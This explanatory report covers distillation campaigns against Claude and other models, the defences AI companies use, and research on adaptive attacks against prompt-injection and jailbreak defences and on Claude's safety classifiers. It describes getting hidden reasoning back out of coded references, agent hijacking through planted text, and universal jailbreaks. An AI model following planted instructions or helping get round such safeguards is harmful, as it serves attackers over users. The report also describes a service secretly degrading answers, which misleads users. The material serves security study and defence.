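The last layer is a small part of a model. In the smallest of the first Llama models, it contains about 131 million weights, less than 2% of the total. Besides multiplying and adding, deeper layers apply functions that change the results in other ways, for example by turning negative numbers into zero, so their effects on the output don't combine as neatly as in the toy model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract more than the last layer, and no immediate practical use for that layer alone. The width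 is a clue to a model's total size, but an outsider would also need to know the number of layers.

### How distillation copies abilities

To distil a model, called the teacher, a developer sends it many prompts and saves the answers. The developer then trains a weaker model, the student, to predict those answers token by token, just as it would train on any other text. The student may have fewer weights and a different arrangement of layers, and its weights start from different values. It can learn to write similar answers without its weights ever resembling the teacher's.

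The student learns mainly what the saved answers demonstrate. A student trained on the teacher's solutions to 100,000 programming problems will probably get better at programming, including at some kinds of problem not in the collection, but it will learn very little about how the teacher writes poetry in Portuguese.

A teacher model's written reasoning is more useful to the student model than its final answers. If the training data gives only the answer to a maths problem, such as 42, the student has to learn how to reach it without being shown the steps. The teacher can also write new exercises, clean up training data, or grade the student's attempts for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many tasks and learns from its scores.

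AI companies routinely distil their own models. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, points out in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that Google makes its cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. Academics distil commercial models for research, and the companies mostly accept this if the result won't compete with them. Toner told the senators that distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of building its own model, but cannot steal a model whole.

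A company that collected another model's answers to copy it would still need an ordinary training run to give its own model general knowledge of language and the world, because the answers would supply too little text. For example, 150 million answers of 1,000 tokens each would come to 150 billion tokens, about 2% of the text used to train Qwen2, and newer models generally use more. The answers would be useful mostly in the later stages of training, when a relatively small amount of good material can have a large effect.

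*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* sets quite a low bar for a successful attack of roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and a real improvement on tests of programming, cyberattack or biology skills. In September the company added that, in its own experiments, distillation had produced significant improvements with fewer exchanges than its rivals had collected. The student model could also become more capable in dangerous subjects that the exchanges barely mentioned, because better reasoning helps with almost everything.

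The teacher's safeguards are much less likely to carry over. A student trained on helpful answers to programming questions has very few examples of refusals to learn from and, like a stolen copy, lacks the teacher's filters.

### The campaigns of 2026

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of getting around this restriction with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to them: over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot mainly sought to copy Claude's skill at programming and using software tools. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers and write out the reasoning behind finished ones. When Anthropic released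 a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

The same month, OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distillation in a memo to a congressional committee, according to Mahmood's testimony to that committee. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science policy director, sent federal agencies a memo about "industrial-scale" campaigns by mostly China-based groups, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

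The numbers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, were much larger.

| Company | Exchanges attributed to it | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

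The totals cover different periods, so they are not directly comparable. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than half of Alibaba's daily average over the three months. An exchange is also not necessarily a training example. Zhipu, for instance, used most of its traffic during ten days in June to clean up material it had already collected.

Alibaba's operation was the largest Anthropic had measured, peaking at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Its operators added the same instruction to every request, making Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Anthropic says Alibaba used the results to train three generations of its Qwen models. Alibaba's staff also used Claude to research model design and help build their training systems.

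According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek got realistic prompts more cheaply by secretly passing some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showing the customers Claude's answers, and keeping exchanges for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period, while its customers thought they were using its Kimi model. One of them, an engineer at a Chinese state-owned company, unknowingly exposed working login details for several large Chinese firms to an American company. DeepSeek also forwarded working login details for a Russian government database.

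Companies can also get Claude's answers without sending it requests of their own. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who got them from apps and services that pass people's requests on to Claude. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a shell company that resold access to American models, apparently to save the exchanges.

### The US government's warning

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, published on 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from American models, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, beginning in late 2024 or earlier. (CISA is the US agency that helps protect civilian networks.) The advisory says the Chinese government probably knew. It calls distillation the core of the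 companies' strategy, and says DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained through distillation.

The agencies say the companies got access through resellers known as transfer stations, through cloud providers, and through premium subscriptions bought in bulk and shared among teams of developers. Their software switched automatically to another route when one was blocked, and checked the quality of the answers in case an American company had tampered with them.

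Some details in the advisory are hard to reconcile. It lists 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and most of the Claude models on the list came out later. DeepSeek updated both models during 2025, which could explain some of this, but not the inclusion of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September 2025, well after the period the agencies give. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI lets anyone download and use. These problems suggest that the agencies compiled the lists carelessly or merged several periods into one, but they don't refute the main accusation.

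### How companies detect it

Distillation is rarely detectable from a single prompt, because many honest customers also ask Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Tens of thousands of variations on that request are suspicious when they come from hundreds of accounts that share payment methods and synchronise their traffic. Anthropic therefore looks at patterns across accounts as well as at individual requests. It also trains classifiers to recognise attempts to elicit Claude's reasoning.

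The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend looking for new accounts that immediately use the maximum allowed, and for subscriptions used far more than one person could manage. At its peak, Alibaba's traffic came from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 exchanges per account per day. If Alibaba had spread the same traffic over 20,000 accounts, each would have had about 150 exchanges a day and might have looked like it belonged to a busy programmer. Using that many accounts is realistic, because Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

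Banning accounts one at a time has little effect. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to another pool. Anthropic now tries to work out which organisation is behind suspicious accounts so it can act against them all at once, and it can require suspicious customers to prove their identity. The agencies also want model developers, cloud providers and resellers to compare records, because each of them may see only a small part of a campaign.

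Toner warns that many of the stricter detection measures would wrongly flag legitimate customers and make American models harder to use. These measures also do little about transcripts bought from resellers, since ordinary users may have written the prompts.

### Making the answers less useful

Companies can also change what customers receive. Since Claude Opus 4, Anthropic has by default shown a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. The summary lets a person follow the main idea but omits most of the steps that a student model would learn from.

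Claude needs access to its full reasoning during a conversation, so the service gives the customer's software a coded reference to it. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references and, in new conversations, got Claude to turn them back into the original reasoning. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which is a common way to get Claude to reveal its reasoning. OpenAI has had a related problem. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported in October that researchers at the company Xint had used a flaw in OpenAI's service to move reasoning from one model to another.

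A model working as an agent writes short comments between its actions, for example to explain why it is opening a particular file. These comments also reveal some of its reasoning, so Anthropic has Haiku 4.5, its small model, rewrite those of 50 to 500 tokens as shorter paraphrases.

To test these defences, Anthropic trained base models (models without the later training that turns them into assistants) on transcripts from its real service. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the defences clearly reduced how much these models gained in programming and cyberattack skills, but the results for biology were mixed. This may be because answers to biology questions often contain the useful facts, so hiding the reasoning removes less of what a model could learn. Programming as an agent depends more on choosing the right next step.

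Anthropic describes the defences as "not yet highly robust" against someone deliberately trying to get around them. A bug also weakened the rewriting of comments on one part of the service for a few days after Fable 5's launch. At the time the report covered, the defences applied only to Fable 5, the company's most capable generally available model, while Alibaba was collecting reasoning from the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cyberattack skills, gave up because of the safeguards, and turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which its staff thought were less well protected. Defending only the newest model may therefore protect a company's lead while still leaving a slightly older model for rivals to copy.

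A harsher defence is to give suspected distillers worse answers without telling them. The agencies recommend making such changes subtly, which Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, considers the most striking part of the advisory. According to a news summary by goargulaainews (2026), Anthropic had already tried this defence, and in June 2026 it apologised for secretly degrading some of Fable 5's answers when it suspected distillation. It said it would instead visibly switch those requests to Opus 4.8. Researchers and competitors had complained that the hidden changes could corrupt their evaluations and legitimate development work.

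The advantage of secrecy is that a distiller who doesn't know an account has been caught may train on bad data for weeks instead of moving to another account. But the accused companies already check the quality of the answers they collect, so they may be more likely to notice the changes than an honest researcher with no reason to be suspicious. Anthropic's visible switch is better when the evidence is uncertain. Secret changes are easier to justify against an account that the company has already tied to a large campaign, although it could ban that account instead.

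### Theft or a breach of terms

American officials and executives often call distillation stealing. According to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026), they object to the scale and targeting of the Chinese campaigns, since the technique itself can be legitimate. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic concluded that the campaigns broke their terms of service, which Toner calls a contractual violation. She adds that a court could treat recreating a competitor's training data as acquiring trade secrets by improper means.

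That argument is probably stronger for hidden reasoning than for ordinary answers. A company that sells answers to millions of people will find it hard to call them secret, but the company takes deliberate steps to conceal the full reasoning. The use of stolen credit cards and other customers' stolen access keys is a much simpler matter, because it would be illegal whatever the answers were for. But resellers may have committed some of that fraud, and prosecutors would have to show what the AI companies knew about it.

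China's government rejects the accusations. Its embassy called the White House's April memo "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. After the September advisory, the Commerce Ministry said that the claims had no legal basis and that distillation was a neutral technique American companies also use, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

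The ministry had said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. This supports its point that the technique is common, but it matters whether the model's developer consents. DeepSeek published R1 under a licence that explicitly allows distillation, while Anthropic forbids it and doesn't offer Claude in China. The Chinese reply also does not address the fake accounts or the customers whose requests went to Claude without their knowledge.

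### How good the attribution is

Chen and Li complain that the advisory gave no evidence. Anthropic described its evidence in more detail in February, when it said it had linked the campaigns to the three companies through internet addresses, technical details of the requests, and in some cases reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, matched details of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with that company's published product plans.

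This is the sort of evidence investigators would want, but outsiders don't have the logs and have to trust Anthropic's reading of them. Anthropic also has a stake in the outcome, because it competes with cheap Chinese models and used the February announcement to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. The agencies' warning makes Anthropic's account somewhat more credible, although the agencies may have relied partly on data from the American companies.

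The finding that these companies used Claude on a large scale is more reliable than the exact figures for how much each one used it. Some of the accounts Anthropic attributed to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because the companies used the same resellers, so Anthropic could easily have attributed some traffic to the wrong company.

### How much of the rivals' progress it explains

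The agencies claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development, based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But scale shows how much the companies wanted the data, not how much it improved their models. Toner thinks distillation gives them at least some benefit but is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. She says Chinese researchers are innovative, and companies can also get American know-how through hacking, insiders and researchers who change jobs.

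A company that trains on distilled data still needs suitable chips. Lawfare reports that DeepSeek's V4 was significantly delayed because the company tried and failed to train it on Huawei's chips, then went back to Nvidia's. DeepSeek estimated that V4 was three to six months behind the best models, a gap that would be consistent with either copying rivals or working well with fewer chips.

A direct test would train the same model twice, once with the American models' answers and once without. Anthropic has done something like this with its own base models and found that the answers help. Only the accused companies could run the test on their own models with the data they collected, and they have little reason to publish the result.

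The answer affects how much effort American companies and the government should put into stopping distillation. If Toner is right, even blocking it completely would slow Chinese developers only somewhat. She therefore favours measures that also help against other threats, such as sharing intelligence and monitoring for all kinds of misuse, and warns against neglecting to protect the weights.

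## Testing defences with attackers who adapt

Even if a model's weights are secure, an attacker may be able to make it misbehave by sending it a crafted input. Researchers have published many defences against such inputs, most with reassuring test results. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team of 14 from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, retested twelve of these defences. They adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

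The results differ so much because the developers had mostly tested with fixed lists of known attacks, or with general-purpose attack programs that they had not adjusted to the defence. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence. Researchers working on image classifiers spent years learning how much adaptive attacks matter.

### Aligned changes and random noise

Tiny changes to a picture can fool a classifier that adds up weighted brightness values, because they can all push the score the same way. Suppose the picture is a handwritten digit with 784 values, every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, and each value moves up or down by 0.05. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the score rises by 784 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 3.92. Random changes mostly cancel out, so the typical shift is √784 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.14, which is 28 times smaller.

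Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed this explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and used it to attack real networks, with the gradient in place of the weights. A type of network that normally misread about 1% of handwritten digits misread 89.4% of those altered by the attack. Networks trained on randomly altered digits still misread 86 to 90% of the attacked digits, while a network trained on digits altered by the attack misread 17.9%.

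The explanation is too simple for deep networks. It assumes that a network behaves almost like a weighted sum near a given picture, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that adversarial changes cross many regions, each with a different weighted sum. The example still shows why testing with random noise is a poor substitute for testing with an attacker.

### Training against the worst case

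Training a model on attacked inputs is called adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues used a quick attack that takes a single step, and a network can learn to resist that step without resisting a better attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the goal more generally, as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

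Here x is a picture, y is its correct label and θ is the model's weights. The attacker adds a change δ from the set S of allowed changes, such as those that alter each brightness value by at most 8/255. L is the loss, which increases as the model's answer gets worse.

The inner max is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed change that does the most damage given the current weights. The developer then has to solve the outer min, which means finding weights that keep this worst-case damage as small as possible on average. A model whose weights solve the problem well would resist every change in S, but the formula gives no guarantee against other changes, such as a sticker or a rotated picture.

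Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps in the direction that increases the loss and returns to S whenever a step leaves it. They started this attack from 100,000 random points around the same picture and always reached a similar loss. This suggested, but did not prove, that other gradient-based methods would not find a much higher loss.

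"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" describes a defence that attacks the current version of the model in each round of training and trains it on the results, so the model faces new attacks as it changes. With a ten-step attack, this takes roughly eleven times as much computing as ordinary training. The paper's best models correctly classified 89% of attacked handwritten digits, but only 46% of attacked pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten categories.

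Later models have done better. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained classifiers with ordinary ones. The most robust model for CIFAR-10 gets 75.28% of attacked pictures right and 93.6% of unaltered ones. The best ordinary model gets 99.5% of unaltered pictures right, so the robust model makes about 13 times as many mistakes on them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) says that adversarial training scales poorly to large models and does not protect against kinds of attack left out of the training.

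### Defences that only hid the gradient

Other defences seemed to avoid these drawbacks. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from papers that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted, all meant to resist an attacker who has the weights. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to attackers. Some processed the picture with steps that have no usable gradient. Others added randomness, so the gradient was different each time, or ran the picture through so many computations that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or became enormous. An attack program that follows the gradient then fails to find adversarial examples, so the defence appears to work even though those examples still exist.

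Athalye and colleagues got around this by estimating the gradient. If a defence cleaned up a picture without changing it much, for instance, they ignored the cleaning step when estimating the gradient. If it used randomness, they averaged the gradient over many runs. They completely broke six of the seven defences and partly broke the seventh. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, also among the nine, held up, with 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10.

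They also listed signs that a defence may be hiding its gradient. One is that attackers without the weights do better than attackers who have them. Another is that random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. A third is that an attacker who may change the picture without limit still sometimes fails, even though that attacker could replace the whole picture.

By 2020 nearly all new defences came with some kind of adaptive test, compared with about a third in 2018. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still broke all thirteen they chose to examine in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, so somebody has to tailor them to each defence.

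Standard attack suites appeared at about the same time. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks that need no manual tuning into AutoAttack. They ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. All but two of the models had lower accuracy than their developers had reported, and 13 were lower by more than ten percentage points. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, then used AutoAttack for a public leaderboard, which supplied the models in Bunzel's comparison.

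Croce and Hein meant their suite as a minimum test. It catches many weak defences with little effort, but a defence that passes still needs testing by someone who has studied how it works.

### Guarantees within a fixed distance

Another approach is to prove that no attack below a certain size can succeed. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, did this by making many copies of a picture, adding random noise to each, and having the classifier vote on them. The class with the most votes is the answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the top class gets a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up gets p_B, then no change smaller than

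R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes about 1.28. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the brightness values.

Suppose σ is 0.5, and the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies a cat and 10% a dog. Then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. The guarantee holds because a small change to the picture shifts the noisy copies too little to bring the cat's share down from 90% to half.

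An attacker could use the whole allowance of 0.64 to change a single brightness value by 163 of the 255 possible steps. Spreading it evenly over all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour picture would change each by less than half a step. The leaderboard's test on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, lets the attacker change every value by four steps. That test shows only the results of the attacks people tried, so it gives no guarantee.

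On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee correct answers for 49% of pictures against changes of up to 0.5, but for only 12% against changes of up to 3. The noise also lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures, to 67% and 44% in those two cases. The method has to run the classifier many times for each picture. It estimates the vote shares from a sample, so there is a small chance that a guarantee is wrong.

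Attackers can also make changes the guarantee does not cover. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes a "Shadow Attack" against certified defences. The attack makes changes that are larger than the guaranteed distance but still hard for people to notice, so it does not contradict the theorem.

Researchers have not managed to give chatbots a comparable general guarantee. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains some of the reasons, as part of its argument that research on attacking and defending language models is making no real progress. Such a guarantee needs a distance within which the right answer should stay the same. Text has no such distance, since adding "not" can reverse a sentence, while two requests with no words in common can mean the same thing. Someone attempting a jailbreak also doesn't have to stay close to any original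 text. They can invent a story, hold a long conversation or split a forbidden question into several innocent ones.

An image classifier can label many noisy copies of a picture from a short list of classes and take the most common label. This is also harder with a chatbot because it may word its answer differently every time, and people may disagree about whether an answer is harmful. Prompt injection is easier to score, because an agent either sent the attacker's email or it didn't, but the attacker can still write anything.

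### Twelve defences tested again

According to Nasr and colleagues, tests of language models' defences had become worse than tests of image classifiers were a decade earlier. This is partly because good attacks on text are harder to automate, since a word can't be changed by a tiny amount the way a pixel's brightness can. Nasr and colleagues therefore used four kinds of attacker.

The gradient-based attacker used the model's internal calculations to choose changes to the wording. The reinforcement-learning attacker was a language model trained with rewards for successful attacks. The search attacker used a language model to revise the most promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 tries per scenario. The fourth kind of attacker was human. The researchers chose the attackers they thought most likely to beat each defence, and used the gradient-based one against only one of the twelve defences.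 They put no tight limit on computing because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing it would take.

They tested eight of the defences in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an AI agent handles things like email, messages and travel bookings. The attacker plants text that the agent will read. The table compares the search attacker to a fixed attack that comes with AgentDojo. MetaSecAlign is itself a model; in the other rows, the agent ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

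| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections | 5% | 96% | 73% |
| Protect AI | Filters suspicious text | 15% | 90% | 39% |
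| PromptGuard | Filters suspicious text | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| Model Armor | Filters suspicious text | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 0% | 89% | 58% |

The figures for the fixed attack come from the new tests. Some developers had reported lower ones, such as 2% for MetaSecAlign in the same simulated workplace.

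The other four defences did no better. RPO adds an optimised instruction to the prompt to prevent jailbreaks, but the reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded 98% of the time and the gradient-based attacker 96%. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to break off harmful answers, failed every time. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes a separate test in which Schwinn and Geisler also beat Circuit Breakers every time, after making three changes to an attack its developers had used. StruQ trains a model to keep instructions separate from data, and Data Sentinel checks whether a piece of text distracts a model from repeating a secret word. Both failed every time, although Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks.

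Repeating the user's request helps only if the planted text seems to conflict with it, and attackers could make their instructions look like part of the job. Filters had trouble partly because many successful attacks read like routine office notes, which a filter can't block without also blocking real notes.

An attack can succeed more often when it is designed with knowledge of the defence. Against MELON on Meta's Llama 3.3, the search attacker's success rate was 76% without that knowledge and 95% with it.

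The success rate also depends on the model. The fixed attack never worked against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence, but the search attacker succeeded 75% of the time without added defences and between 47% and 81% of the time with them. Nasr and colleagues think they could raise these figures much higher with more attempts, which is plausible but untested. Their headline figure of 90% therefore does not apply to every model, although an agent that attackers hijack half the time is hardly safe.

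They also left out a promising group of defences that includes a system called CaMeL. These make the agent decide on its actions before it reads any outside text, so planted instructions generally cannot add new actions. The attacks would have failed against these defences in most of the chosen scenarios. The drawback is that an agent often needs to read something before it can know what to do, for example when a user asks it to deal with whatever is in the inbox.

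### The human contest

More than 500 people entered the contest, which had $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges. They attacked agents in AgentDojo and could watch the agents' reasoning and actions, but they did not know which defences were in place. Shorter successful attacks earned more points. Between them, the entrants beat all 40 challenges.

The search attacker also tried 29 of these scenarios and succeeded in 69%, while the participants collectively succeeded in all 29. The comparison favours the humans because up to several hundred people worked on each scenario, while the program had a single run. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the program did better than the other two.

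Most attempts failed. Against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded when the model had no defence, and 0.4% succeeded with MELON in place. The contest counted an attack as successful only if the agent also finished the user's task. MELON clearly made attacks harder, but with so many people trying, someone still succeeded.

### What a sound test requires

A test needs a threat model that states what the attacker wants, what they can see and change, and how many attempts they get. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines from the years when the field focused on image classifiers, points out that the harm and the likely method of attack depend on where people use the system. For example, testers can check whether someone who controls one incoming email, sees only the agent's replies and has 1,000 attempts can make the agent forward a confidential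 file, but they can't test a general claim that it "resists prompt injection".

The attackers in a test should know how the defence works. Security engineers have followed this principle since 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designs leak, and attackers can learn a lot by trial and error. Nasr and colleagues advise developers to try to break their own defence by hand, then make it easy for others to try.

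The attackers also need enough computing power and time. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, ten attempts will succeed at least once about 10% of the time, and 500 attempts more than 99% of the time. A reported attack success rate of 1% is therefore almost useless without the number of attempts the attacker had. More attempts of the same kind don't always help, though. Nasr and colleagues' search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 attempts, at which point switching to another kind of attacker may be better.

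The test should include many harmless inputs, because a filter that blocks everything also stops every attack. If a service receives a million legitimate requests a day and its filter wrongly blocks 1% of them, 10,000 requests fail. The developer has to use the same filter settings for the harmless inputs as for the attacks. Otherwise, the attack results could come from a strict filter and the rate of wrongly blocked requests from a lenient one. In AgentDojo, Protect AI and PIGuard nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks that the agent completed, which attack success rates alone would not show.

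Researchers also have to check the scoring. In the test of StruQ, the reinforcement-learning attacker learned to get high scores by repeating a phrase many times. The researchers could learn little about the defence from those scores, so they checked successful attacks by hand. Rando and colleagues warn about the opposite error. If a defence uses a filter similar to the AI model that judges the test, both may miss the same harmful answers, and the defence will look nearly perfect.

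A defence can meet all these requirements and still fail later against a better attack. Even a good test can show only that capable people tried hard to break the defence and could not.

### Controls outside the model

Two studies from 2026 suggest that ordinary software can protect a model better than the model can protect itself. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with more than 20,000 attacks from an AI attacker that learned from its failures and tried to make a model reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. The only defence that did not fail was a program that checked each answer before the user saw it, which let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

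This is a strong result for a fairly easy problem. A program can search an answer for a known password, but it can't recognise dangerous advice about biology the same way, because that advice could take too many forms to list.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a defence that works outside the model. The attack success rate was 4.2% at first and 2.6% under an adaptive attack. These results are preliminary and come from three runs. An adaptive attack should normally do at least as well as an ordinary one, so the lower figure may be due to chance or a weak attack. The results are encouraging, but the defence still needs to be tested against stronger attackers.

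### Whether real attackers are as strong as the testers

Defenders can object that these tests give attackers unrealistic advantages. A criminal usually doesn't have the weights, can't see a filter's confidence scores and may lose their account after a few suspicious requests. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers, and they did not set out to measure how much work each defence adds for an attacker.

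With no defence on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search attacker typically needed 13 attempts to find a successful attack. With the PIGuard filter, it needed 46 in the cases where it succeeded. Suppose the company has a 5% chance of noticing each attempt and banning the account. The attacker would then have about a 51% chance of making 13 attempts without a ban, but only about a 9% chance of making 46. A filter that doesn't stop every attack could therefore still be useful in a service that monitors its customers.

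Bans work less well against attackers who can open new accounts, as those behind the distillation campaigns did by the thousand. They are also less useful against prompt injection, because an attacker can buy the same assistant, practise on their own inbox, and send the victim only the email that worked. The company might notice the practice, but the victim's account would show only one attempt. If the attacker can run a similar model and filter on their own computers, the company might not see the practice at all.

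Several imperfect defences may be good enough in combination, and companies increasingly use them this way. Anthropic, for example, puts safety classifiers around Claude and pays people to try to break them. Rando and colleagues agree that layers of protection have reduced harm, but warn that complicated, secret systems are harder for outsiders to test. Nasr and colleagues also got past combinations of filters. Developers therefore cannot multiply the failure rates of individual layers to estimate how often the whole system will fail, because an attack that gets past one filter may well get past the next.

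Some researchers also point out that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues think this may be true of typical attacks but see little improvement against the strongest ones. The difference matters more for some harms than for others. A company that stops 99 of 100 attempts to write spam has prevented most of the damage, but if the model gives one capable person working instructions for a biological weapon, stopping the other 99 may not matter much.

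## Claude's safety classifiers and the people paid to break them

Making a chemical or biological weapon takes many steps, and an amateur would need reliable help with most of them. Anthropic has therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get a model to answer nearly any forbidden question in a subject. A trick that works for only one question is less useful to amateurs, who can't tell whether the answer is right and will soon need another trick. Since May 2025, Anthropic has run safety classifiers around its most capable models, and it pays outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks that get past them.

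### How the classifiers work

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first version of Claude's safety classifiers. That version starts from a list of rules in plain English, called a constitution. For chemical weapons, the rules forbid questions about obtaining, purifying or mass-producing restricted chemicals. They allow questions about common medicines, household chemicals and school chemistry, so that the classifiers don't block ordinary chemistry.

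Anthropic generated the training examples with a language model that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, so it did not need to collect real conversations with weapon-makers. The model wrote questions and answers on each topic in the constitution. Other programs translated and reworded these examples or disguised them with known jailbreak techniques, and a model also invented new attacks. If Anthropic starts to worry about a new danger, it can edit the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

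Anthropic uses the examples to train two classifiers, both of which are language models. The input classifier reads the whole prompt. The output classifier reads only the answer, and after each new token it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the service stops the answer. Because the check runs after each token, customers can still watch text appear as the model writes it. The input classifier is also trained to block requests for answers in a private code, because the output classifier would not be able to interpret those answers.

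### The first bounty

A bug bounty is an offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. Anthropic ran one through HackerOne, a company that organises them, and invited 405 of 800 applicants, of whom about 183 actively participated. It offered them up to $15,000 to find one method that made Claude answer ten forbidden questions about weapons. Anthropic described the system's design to them and, for most of the programme, told them which answers had succeeded and let them try once more. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent about 4,720 hours on it, but the true figure could be from 3,242 to 7,417.

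An answer counted as a success if it had at least half as much important detail as an unprotected model's answer. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. Anthropic paid $95,000, mostly for partial successes. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and the best participant succeeded on six across several reports.

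On a sample of the participants' prompts, attacks succeeded 14% of the time against Claude with only its trained refusals, compared with 16% against a model with no refusals. Adding the input classifier reduced the success rate to 2%, and adding both the input and output classifiers reduced it to 0.5%.

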